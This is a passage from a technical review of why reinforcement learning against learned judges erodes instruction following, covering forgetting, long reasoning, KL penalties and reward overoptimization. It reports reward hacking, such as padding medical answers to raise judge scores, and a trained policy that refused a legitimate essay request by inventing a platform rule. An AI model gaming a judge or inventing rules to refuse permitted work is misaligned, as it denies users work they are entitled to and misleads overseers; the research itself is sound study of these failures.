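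Instruction following changed little in these runs. When math training was added after chat, the combined IFEval and IFBench score fell from 25.9 to 24.4 for Qwen and rose from 20.4 to 21.3 for Llama. But both models started without any instruction training, so they had little instruction-following ability to lose. The *CARE-RL* experiment is more relevant here because its model had just learned to follow constraints when a chat stage with a learned judge lowered its score by 1.7 points.

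Some apparent forgetting may be a change in how the model formats its answers. When Cai and colleagues trained Qwen on math, then chat, then instruction following, its math score ended at 0.9. Its score on general knowledge and logic was 35.3, higher than when chat training came first, so the model had not lost its abilities across the board. It may have stopped giving math answers in the expected form. In a related test, math scores collapsed during chat training unless the math stage had also rewarded a strict answer format.

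Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found less forgetting. They used five text environments, including a shopping site, a search tool and a household simulator. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one environment and then in another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The shopping score fell from 86.50 to 86.32 after training on TextCraft, a crafting game. Across the 20 pairs, the score in the first environment fell by 2.0 points on average, but seven scores fell by more than 3 points. The TextCraft score fell from 80.88 to 71.63 after training on search.

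The same experiments also show a larger loss in a skill that reinforcement learning had never trained. The model's score on the shopping site fell from 28.59 before any of this training to 10.25 after training only on BabyAI, a grid world. BabyAI lists the available actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on the list. This loss was an exception, since training in one environment slightly improved scores in the others on average. But when a policy is trained on a judge's score, instruction following is often in the same position as the shopping skill, because the policy learned it earlier and the new training doesn't reward it.

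### What carries over to a learned judge

Most of these experiments used correctness rewards, which a model can maximize with a small change to its behavior. Maximizing a learned judge's score can require a much larger one. In the earlier example about autumn leaves, the starting model writes a good compliant answer with probability 0.6, a good but noncompliant bulleted answer with probability 0.3, and a poor answer with probability 0.1. If the reward accepts both good answers, the nearest perfect policy is at a distance of −log 0.9, or 0.11, and complies 67% of the time. If a judge gives its top score only to the bulleted answer, the nearest perfect policy is at a distance of −log 0.3, or 1.2, and never complies. Reinforcement learning moves toward the nearest perfect policy in both cases, but with this judge that policy is much further from the starting model.

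*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) argues that staged reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the policy keeps trying old behaviors and retains those that still earn reward. This mechanism could plausibly preserve math skills that also help with code, but it doesn't protect a behavior that the score doesn't measure.

Online training against a learned judge has produced large losses. Çağatan and colleagues' policy learned from its own answers, with a KL penalty, and still lost 12.6 points on IFEval. In *CARE-RL*, math training with a correctness reward lowered the instruction-following score by only 1.1 points, about the size of the noise. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast within one model. Further supervised training on reasoning lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's IFEval score from 61.37 to 52.13. Reinforcement learning on math then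 recovered much of the average loss across six tests but left the IFEval score at 52.31.

Forgetting is therefore a good explanation for losses under supervised distillation and a possible one for small losses under reinforcement learning. It is less convincing as the whole explanation for a loss of 12 points. Either training on the judge's score moved the policy much further than a correctness reward would have, or the judge gave higher scores to answers that broke instructions.

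### Separating forgetting from a selection effect

To tell these apart, a researcher could track a constraint, such as writing only in lowercase letters, that has zero correlation with the score among answers to the same prompt. The researcher can enforce this by adjusting the scores so that compliant and noncompliant answers to each prompt have the same average. If compliance still falls, the judge's preference about that constraint can't be the cause. A covariance between compliance and how much more likely each answer became would still show up in the Price equation, but it would come from shared weights and not from the score.

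The comparison run would use the original scores and stop at the same KL divergence from the starting model. An equal decline in instruction following in both runs would suggest forgetting, while a decline only in the run with the original scores would suggest selection.

A word limit would be a poor choice for this test, because the model could learn to write at length on prompts without a limit and carry that habit over to prompts with one. Selection and shared weights would then both contribute to the loss. It would be more useful to compare compliance with maximum and minimum lengths. Selection for long answers should make the model worse at staying under a maximum and better at reaching a minimum, whereas forgetting how to follow length instructions should make it worse at both.

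## Fourth explanation: the ability remains but long reasoning keeps it from being used

A model may break a word limit that it is still able to keep. Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a constraint in the prompt can be thousands of tokens back when the answer begins. If this is the cause, training hasn't damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, but it encourages long reasoning that keeps the model from using that ability.

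Most of the evidence comes from models trained to solve math problems, either with rewards for correct answers or on reasoning that a stronger model wrote. It shows that a similar loss can happen without a learned judge, but not that training on a judge's score causes the loss in this way.

### Constraints on math problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a test that adds constraints to math problems. Its 420 prompts range from primary-school exercises to competition problems, and each has one to three constraints, such as writing only in lowercase or ending with an exact phrase. A program checks the constraints, and a separate score records whether the final answer is correct. As in FollowBench, the hard score requires meeting every constraint and the soft score gives partial credit.

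Qwen3-14B scored highest among 23 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, with a hard accuracy of 50.7% and a soft accuracy of 67.1%. Adding the constraints lowered its math score from 71.4% to 64.3%.

In the three models whose answers Fu and colleagues grouped by length of reasoning, compliance fell as the reasoning got longer. Difficulty could explain some of this decline, because harder problems take more reasoning and models also broke more constraints on the hardest problems. In another experiment, the researchers kept the problems the same and added the word "Wait" whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, tried to stop reasoning. Its soft accuracy fell as the number of these extensions rose from two to eight.

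They also trained this model with reinforcement learning on math, using different limits on response length. Responses over the limit earned no reward, which pushed the model toward shorter reasoning.

| Length limit in training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
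| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

The trend fits the explanation, but the effect is small. The fall in hard accuracy from 17.14 to 14.29 is a difference of only 12 prompts, which could easily be chance. The results at the shortest and longest limits differ by 20 prompts.

Teaching Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training, to reason caused larger losses. Its hard accuracy fell from 15.95 to 7.86 after supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning, and to 10.48 after reinforcement learning alone. But when the reward included a small bonus for marking off the reasoning with special tokens, hard accuracy fell only to 14.52. Much of the loss under reinforcement learning may therefore have come from the model failing to separate its reasoning from its answer, rather than from the length of the reasoning. The bonus made little difference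 for two models that had already specialized in math.

Fu and colleagues then repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3% for Qwen3-32B, so this model could meet many of the constraints it had been breaking. Its math score fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The small DeepSeek model gained 4.5 points of hard accuracy and lost 9.3 points in math. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained less than a point of soft accuracy and lost 21.9 points in math. The drop in math scores fits Xu's reading of MathIF, in which correctness and compliance compete for the model's capacity. Alternatively, reopening finished reasoning may sometimes have spoiled a correct solution.

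### The same weights with and without reasoning

Models can get worse at following instructions without any change in their weights, which forgetting can't explain. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models the same instructions twice, asking once for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning first. Reasoning lowered IFEval scores in 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct met 75.2% of constraints without reasoning and 59.0% with it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%. All the models also did worse with reasoning on ComplexBench, whose instructions combine constraints that depend on one another. The reasoning prompt required a set layout for the reasoning and the answer, which may have caused some of the weaker models' errors.

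Li and colleagues read the answers that changed. Reasoning often helped with constraints that take deliberate effort, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and neglected a simple rule, or when it added something helpful that broke a constraint, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

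They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For each token of the answer, they averaged the attention on the words that stated the constraints. This average was usually lower after reasoning, and the mean drop was larger when reasoning had made the answer worse.

A fall in attention to the constraint is hard to interpret because attention weights add up to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly, a ten-token constraint would get 5% of it in a context of 200 tokens and 0.5% in a context of 2,000, even if the model was just as able to use the constraint. The difference in attention between cases where reasoning helped and cases where it did harm is better evidence, but it is only a correlation, and the published examples come mainly from very small models.

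Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, warns that attention weights alone are a misleading measure and instead compares a model's internal states. Xiang gave small models two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the internal states remained. After t tokens of text, the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to

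t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7

in trained models, beyond the first layers. At α = 0.6, text ten times as long leaves a quarter of the difference. Increasing attention to an instruction as the text grew made models follow it better, but also made them echo it. The result may not carry over fully to reasoning, because the text in these experiments had nothing to do with the prompts. A model's own reasoning can restate a word limit and so bring it closer to the answer.

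Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.15 across models and tests. This conflicts with the decline in MathIF, but they compared results on the same prompt, which removes much of the effect of difficulty. Harder problems therefore probably explain part of the decline in MathIF's grouped answers. The experiment with "Wait" still suggests that very long reasoning can reduce compliance, at least in one small model.

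Some models could correct their own violations. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reviewed its reasoning and answer and revised the answer if necessary, its IFEval score rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, above the 63.6% it got by answering directly. Reviewing and revising in this way made most models worse on ComplexBench.

### Results from 2026

Some newer models have a built-in switch for reasoning, which allows a cleaner comparison. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested five Qwen3 models this way. Turning reasoning on lowered strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval in all five, by 0.55 to 3.52 points. In four Hunyuan models, from another developer, accuracy was unchanged or rose by up to 3.33 points.

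These averages are small, but 10% to 20% of prompts in the Qwen3 models changed between pass and fail. Reasoning helped with constraints that require counting or planning, including word counts, and hurt with those that a single wrong character can break, such as a ban on commas. Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models. For the prompt about autumn leaves, reasoning would probably help the model stay under 100 words.

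Longer final answers explain much of the drop in compliance with exact rules, since they give the model more chances to break one. Compliance fell by 8.5 points overall, but by only about 2 points when Senthil Kumar compared answers of similar length.

Another experiment suggests that some failures begin before the model has written any reasoning. For exact rules that a model followed only with reasoning off, Senthil Kumar copied internal activity from the run with reasoning off into the run with reasoning on. Each copy replaced one component in one layer, and only while the model was processing the prompt. In 52% of cases, at least one of these replacements restored compliance. Distance between the constraint and the answer can't be the whole cause of these failures, because turning reasoning on already changes how the model processes the prompt. However, some of the replacements may have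 worked by making the model reason less.

*ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in, and found that even the best of several open models obeyed in fewer than 25% of cases. This raises a similar problem for an explanation based on distance, because these instructions apply from the first token of the reasoning, when no long text separates them from the model's output. Perhaps training had never rewarded models for following instructions in their reasoning.

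The problem seems smaller in more capable reasoning models. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted 812 violations by o4-mini and 1,061 by DeepSeek R1, and reports that GPT-5 did substantially better with a medium amount of reasoning. It concludes that the quality of reasoning matters more than its presence. In math, though, *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found that models that reason step by step often fail by breaking the output requirements, while models that answer directly are more likely to make reasoning errors. Most of the models compared date from 2025, so the results are a weak guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

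### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

If reinforcement learning leaves most of a model intact, an ability that seems to have disappeared is more likely to still be there. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over 600 steps of GRPO on math. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains one sparse autoencoder on internal activity from the starting model and all later checkpoints together. Each feature then keeps the same meaning, so the researchers can track it throughout training.

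The changes were small and gradual. About ten features accounted for much of the shift, and the largest change was more than four times as big near the output as in an early layer. Features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps, while several that weakened were active on the content of the problem or on connecting text.

To test whether these features mattered, Du and colleagues strengthened them artificially in the starting model.

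| Model | Correct and in required format | Correct in any format | Used required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model, features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Most of the measured gain thus came from putting answers in the right format, which the reward required and the starting model rarely used. Longer training also changed more than formatting. In a further run of 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

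Du and colleagues didn't test instruction following. Their results make it plausible that a model trained on math still understands a ban on bullet points, but a small change in formatting near the output could make it break the ban. A learned judge that rewards long, elaborate answers might also change the model much more than the reward in their study did.

*RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight changes from reasoning training with those from instruction tuning of the same base model. The main directions of the two were nearly at right angles, which suggests that reasoning training had not simply reversed what instruction tuning does. But unrelated directions are usually close to right angles in a space with so many dimensions. Adding the instruction-tuned model's changes to the reasoning model improved compliance, but this brings in the ability from another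 model, so it doesn't show that the reasoning model still had it.

### Testing whether an ability is lost or unused

Whether an ability is unused or lost is a matter of degree. It is unused if a reminder, more samples or a few training updates bring it back, and lost if relearning it takes about as much training as learning it the first time.

If repeating the instruction near the answer restores compliance, the model can still follow it. The researcher should give the starting model the same reminder, because reminders can help any model. If both models improve equally, the gap between them remains unexplained. The reminder's placement also matters. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* reports higher IFEval scores after inserting a sentence such as "I should ensure the answer..." at the start of the reasoning. That position is almost as far from the answer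 as the prompt is, so a reminder can help by steering the reasoning as well as by being closer to the answer.

The rest of the prompt also has to stay the same. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added five arithmetic problems to IFEval prompts, and compliance fell by 17 to 20 points in o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. When the prompt stated the constraint prominently and ended with a reminder, compliance was 92% to 100%. But this version also left out the original writing task, so the reminder may explain only part of the high compliance.

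**Sampling many answers.** If a model complies with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one compliant answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Sampling a model repeatedly can show whether it still has an ability it rarely uses. A model whose compliance has fallen from 70% to 20% would still produce at least one compliant answer in 16 attempts 97% of the time. Du and colleagues used this test on 29 math problems that a model had solved only after reinforcement learning. The starting model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts at each, so training had made correct solutions more likely without creating the ability to find them. For instruction following, a researcher would instead sample the trained model on prompts where only the starting model had complied.

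Simple constraints need an extra check, because a model can meet them by accident. If 5% of answers are under 100 words when nobody asks for a limit, 64 answers will include at least one that short 96% of the time. The researcher should also sample answers to the prompt without the constraint. If stating the limit doesn't make short answers more common, the model isn't responding to it, however many samples pass.

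**Brief retraining.** A reminder can fail even when the ability is intact. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, shows this for the reverse case, in which instruction tuning damaged reasoning. A model trained repeatedly on the same 579 math solutions fell from 95.4% to 59.3% on a math test after 20 aggressive updates on everyday instructions. A comparison model trained on each solution only once kept its score. Prompting the damaged model to continue with "Wait" recovered only 41% of the extra loss, which met Sheikh's preset criterion for a lost ability.

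Five updates on new math solutions then closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on answers to ordinary chat prompts, which showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no math, did equally well. So few examples, especially those with almost no math, could hardly have retaught the model mathematics. An equivalent test for instruction following would be to train the model briefly on a few types of constraint and then measure its performance on others. Recovery on the untrained types would suggest that the general ability had survived, while recovery only on the trained types could just be new learning.

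Longer retraining is a good remedy for the loss of instruction following but a poor test of this explanation. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models for 260 steps on instructions with up to five constraints, mixed with math and science questions. They used programs to check the exact constraints and trained a reward model to check the others, without labels from a stronger model. To train the reward model, they treated answers written with a constraint in the prompt as compliant and answers written before it was added as violations. They still relied on GPT-4o to write the constraints.

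R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's loose IFEval score rose from 61.7% to 71.7%, while its average on six reasoning and knowledge tests stayed at 52.0. Compliance can therefore improve without weakening reasoning, although reasoning did get worse when Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint. But 260 training steps are enough to teach a model something new, so the gain doesn't show that the model already had the ability.

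### Whether this explains losses under a learned judge

Long reasoning can't explain the main losses under learned judges. The checklist study and Çağatan and colleagues' experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Llama-3 model, neither of which normally reasons at length before answering. When Weng and colleagues trained a reasoning model on a prompted judge's overall score, the model's IFEval score rose.

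The ability could still go unused for a reason other than long reasoning. In the checklist study, for instance, the policy trained on Skywork's scores could apparently still write much of what the prompt asked for, but often surrounded it with text that broke the rules.

If a policy reasons before answering, a researcher could test it and its starting model with reasoning switched on and off. If the policy follows instructions worse than the starting model only when reasoning is on, the reasoning is probably responsible. If it is worse by the same amount in both settings, something else is the cause.

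## Whether staying close to the starting model protects instruction following

The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the starting model, whatever the change. If the policy is forgetting how to follow instructions, even a small penalty should stop the drift and protect instruction following broadly, because breaking constraints doesn't raise the judge's score. But if answers that break constraints score higher, training pushes the policy toward them, and the penalty can only limit how far it moves.

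In the earlier example about autumn leaves, the judge preferred the long bulleted answer, and compliance fell from 70% to 21% at β = 1. At β = 5, compliance would fall only to 59%, but the average score would rise only from 6.3 to 6.7, when 8 was possible. If the judge had scored all the answers equally, compliance would have stayed at 70% for any positive β.

### What the penalty covers

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the penalized objective as an average over the training prompts and the policy's own answers to them, so the penalty depends only on how the policy answers those prompts.

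Suppose 2% of the training prompts carry a constraint, and compliance on them falls from 90% to 10%. Counting only whether an answer complies, the divergence on those prompts is

0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.9) + 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 0.8 · ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats

Averaged over all the training prompts, the divergence is 0.02 × 1.76, or about 0.035 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural). If the model gave up compliance entirely, the divergence would be only a little higher, at 2.3 nats on the constrained prompts and 0.046 on average.

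A developer who monitors total divergence could easily miss a change this small. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a divergence of about 0.43 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against a reward model using PPO with a KL penalty. Under GRPO without the penalty, divergence grew from about 0.25 to 0.74. If those figures are totals per answer, a near-complete collapse of compliance on 2% of prompts would add less than a tenth to the PPO figure. If they are averages per token, the collapse would add a much smaller share.

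The charge is also small compared with the scores. Suppose that, on the constrained prompts, answers that break the constraint all score the same amount above those that meet it. For compliance to fall from 90% to 10%, the odds have to change by a factor of 81, which happens at the optimum when the gap in scores is β · ln 81, or 4.4β. At β = 0.04 this is 0.18 points. To keep compliance at 80% against a judge that prefers violations by half a point, β would have to be about 0.6. (Under GRPO, the gap counts roughly in standard deviations and not in points.)

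The protection is weaker because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt. If the policy learns to add detail in general, this can raise scores on the 98% of prompts without constraints and break the constraints on the other 2%. At β = 0.04, the lost compliance adds only 0.0014 points to the average penalty, so almost any improvement in the average score would outweigh that increase.

If no training prompt contains a constraint, the penalty does not measure compliance. It can still help indirectly, since a policy that changes less on the training prompts will often change less on other prompts. How much it helps is uncertain, because divergence on the training prompts did not consistently predict forgetting on IFEval.

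### How training software applies it

The same β can have different effects in different implementations. Lambert notes that PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the usual GRPO version, which adds a low-variance estimate called K3 to the loss, has a biased gradient. When the answers come from the current policy, the expected gradient at each token is that of KL(π₀ ‖ π) rather than KL(π ‖ π₀).

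The two orders nearly agree while the policy is close to the starting model, but they differ when compliance collapses. Abandoning a constraint that the starting model met 90% of the time adds at most 2.3 nats to KL(π ‖ π₀), while KL(π₀ ‖ π) grows without limit as compliance approaches zero. The GRPO version should therefore protect compliance better in principle, but in practice it has to learn from sampled answers, and a policy that almost never complies will produce few compliant samples for the penalty to reinforce. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the bias by weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

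### Penalties of different strengths on health questions

Çağatan and colleagues' online runs provide the closest comparison on a test of constraints. In those runs, the KL penalty prevented only about a fifth of the loss on IFEval. The difference is about 16 prompts and may be partly noise.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested several penalty strengths in a case where the decline was larger, though it was not a decline in constraint compliance. The paper trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical questions, each with a list of criteria. A judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was a weighted sum of these verdicts. The trained models were then tested on HealthBench, which is built from health conversations, and another model graded their answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each question, similar to those in training.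 *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that reflect a consensus of physicians and were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly.

Without a penalty, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and the 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The 4B model's answers became about four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

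The table shows the results of adding a KL penalty to the 4B model's training. The trained models' figures are averages over three runs.

| 4B model | Appropriateness | Coverage | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| β = 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| β = 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

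The two weaker penalties removed most of the gain in coverage but almost none of the damage to appropriateness. If forgetting were the cause, a weak penalty should have done the opposite, protecting appropriateness first and reducing reward only slightly. At β = 0.04 the model recovered most of its appropriateness, and the paper concludes that this happened only because learning had stopped. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because about a third of the coverage gain remained and the run did better than β = 0.01 on both measures. Still, no penalty in the table kept most of the coverage gain without the damage.

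A second grader, from the same family as the training judge, scored appropriateness at 69.8 without a penalty, 58.9 at β = 0.01 and 75.2 at β = 0.04. The paper doesn't explain why the weaker penalty lowered the score.

There is good evidence that the reward itself caused the loss. Before any training, editing the starting model's answers to name an additional medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore gain more reward by adding items than it lost by omitting the key recommendation. Supervised training on stored answers from the same collection of medical and other prompts raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the subject matter didn't cause the loss.

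Shorter answers alone didn't help. Halving the response limit cut the average length by 42% but left appropriateness at 27.1. Changing how the reward combined the criteria worked better, raising appropriateness to 34.9 when the judge gave credit only for groups of criteria that an answer met together. The wording of the criteria was unchanged. The paper's full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and names conditions that void its credit. It reached 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage.

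ProRubric also responded better to the penalty. At β = 0.01, it scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the original reward. A moderate penalty may therefore help once the reward is less harmful, even if it can't fix a bad reward.

These results apply to instruction following only by analogy. Appropriateness concerns medical judgment and focus, and a model could give a well-judged answer that ignores a word limit. The effect also varied by subject. On a common set of criteria for appropriateness, training with the original kind of reward lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue but raised them by 16.0 in writing.

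### A judge told to put instructions first

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty on general chat prompts. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. The grading prompt prioritized following the user's instruction precisely over helpfulness, accuracy and detail, so the gold score is more relevant to instruction following than most preference scores.

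Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave a score without reasoning first. Without a penalty, the training judge's scores rose while the gold scores eventually fell. They repeated the run with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and found similar behavior at every weight, so they left the penalty out of their other runs.

In one of those other runs, which used a judge that reasoned before scoring, the policy refused a user's request for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. It invented a platform rule against such requests and added comments praising its own refusal. The gold-standard judge treated the invented rule as real and judged 9 to be the right score. The same policy won 89.6% of comparisons against a fixed set of Gemini 2.0 Flash answers in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard's second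 version.

Liu and colleagues didn't test a penalty with the reasoning judges, but a weak one might not have prevented these refusals. If the starting model would write such a refusal once in a billion attempts, a policy that always refused that way would have a KL divergence from it of ln(10⁹), or about 21 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be about 2 points, so the policy would still gain if the judge scored the refusal 3 points above an honest attempt. The penalty might nevertheless have helped by making the policy less likely to discover such refusals.

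### Evidence that the penalty protects other abilities

*APO* (2025) gives the forgetting explanation better support. It trained a model that handles both images and text to reason, with and without a KL penalty. The model without the penalty did better on the reasoning tasks at most training steps, while the one with the penalty did consistently better on general benchmarks. *APO* attributes the difference to forgetting. This suggests a penalty can protect abilities outside the training task while somewhat reducing performance on that task. However, the model was trained on reasoning tasks, not on scores from a learned judge that might favor responses that break constraints.

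Even for forgetting, the penalty may often have little to do, since Shenfeld and colleagues saw almost none under reinforcement learning without it.

### Early stopping and heavy tails

Doubts about the penalty go back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human raters and supplied the gold score, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. When Gao and colleagues trained a policy against a small reward model, the gold score first rose and then fell. It closely followed

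gold score = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The peak is where the derivative is zero, at ln d = a/b − 1. Past that point, more training makes answers worse by the gold standard even as the reward keeps rising.

In Gao and colleagues' runs with different KL penalties, a penalized policy had the same gold score as an unpenalized one that had moved equally far from the starting model, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given distance, the penalty raised only the small reward model's score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and their policies were GPT-3 models, which are far weaker than current ones. Liu and colleagues consider their own result consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding.

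If compliance behaves like the gold score, a developer could get the same protection by saving the policy regularly and choosing an earlier version. Gao and colleagues didn't measure compliance, but they pointed out that a very small, well-targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behavior while adding little divergence. The 2% example is a case of this.

Offline training follows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

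In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when a KL penalty can guarantee a good outcome despite errors in the reward. They treated the reward as true utility plus an error, and found that the answer depends on how common extreme errors are, and in particular on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

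Suppose a policy gives answers that score 1,000 points one time in a thousand, which raises its average reward by about 1 point. If the starting model's reward has a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability 1/t², the starting model already produces such answers once in a million, and the policy's KL divergence from it is only about 0.006 nats. Under an exponential tail, where the probability is e^(−t), the divergence is about 1 nat. For any given gain in average reward, the divergence under the heavy tail approaches zero as the score of the rare answers grows. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying almost identical to the starting model and being no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

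They also proved that if utility and error are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty eventually raises utility to any desired level. Independence is the doubtful condition for instruction following. If a judge overrates long answers, its error is largest on the answers most likely to exceed a word limit, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Scores from real reward models don't seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the starting model and raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. A judge that scores from 0 to 10 can't produce extreme rewards.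 Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore an unlikely cause of the measured losses, since they can occur whenever the judge has an ordinary preference for the wrong answers.

### Current practice

Developers who leave out the penalty mostly do so for reasons unrelated to instruction following. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe for training on mathematics, argues that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway, whereas training on human preferences aims to adjust behavior without moving far. *DAPO* also uses a rule to check the final answer, which avoids the errors of a learned judge.

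*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning recipes, lists several other recipes that drop the penalty and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that keep it and still report substantial improvements. The Skywork-OR1 team found that the penalty pulled the policy back so close to the reference model that its score on a mathematics competition stopped rising. *MiMo* (2025) reports that training stayed stable without the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing it common practice and finds that doing so didn't lead to over-optimization. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it for a practical reason, because the policy and the reference model wouldn't both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

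Practice is more mixed with learned judges. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model collapsed early, and the penalty and other stabilizing techniques together extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these techniques, and leaving them out gave similar or slightly better results. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adjusts the penalty's strength by subject and uses a weak penalty or none for mathematics.

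*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried values of β from 0.03 to 0.10 for models trained to summarize posts, and from 0.2 to 0.4 in runs with reference resets, which replace the reference model with a more recent version of the policy. A reset weakens any protection of old behavior, because compliance the policy lost before the reset no longer counts as a departure from the reference model.

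*CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalyst research, is unusual in keeping the penalty expressly to prevent training from eroding adherence to formatting constraints. This is the stated purpose, not a measured benefit. The penalty can cover those constraints directly only if the training prompts include them.

### A penalty on prompts with constraints

A developer could fix the coverage by computing a second penalty on a separate set of prompts, all of which contain constraints:

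maximize E[ r ] − β · KL on training prompts − γ · KL on constraint prompts

The judge wouldn't have to score the answers to the constraint prompts, since the penalty needs only the two models' probabilities. The fall in compliance from 90% to 10% would add 1.76 nats to the second penalty, compared with 0.035 to the first, so it would count fifty times as much at the same weight.

The second penalty would also put a known limit on the loss of compliance. By Pinsker's inequality, compliance can't change by more than √(KL/2), so if the divergence on the constraint prompts averages 0.02 nats, average compliance on them can't fall by more than 10 percentage points. An average of 0.02 nats over all the training prompts would give a much weaker guarantee, because the whole divergence could be concentrated on the 2% with constraints, where it would average 1 nat.

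*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses a similar design to keep a reasoning model's answers from becoming too uniform. Its divergence has two parts, each computed on a different set of prompts. But a penalty on separate constraint prompts still seems untested as a way to preserve instruction following.

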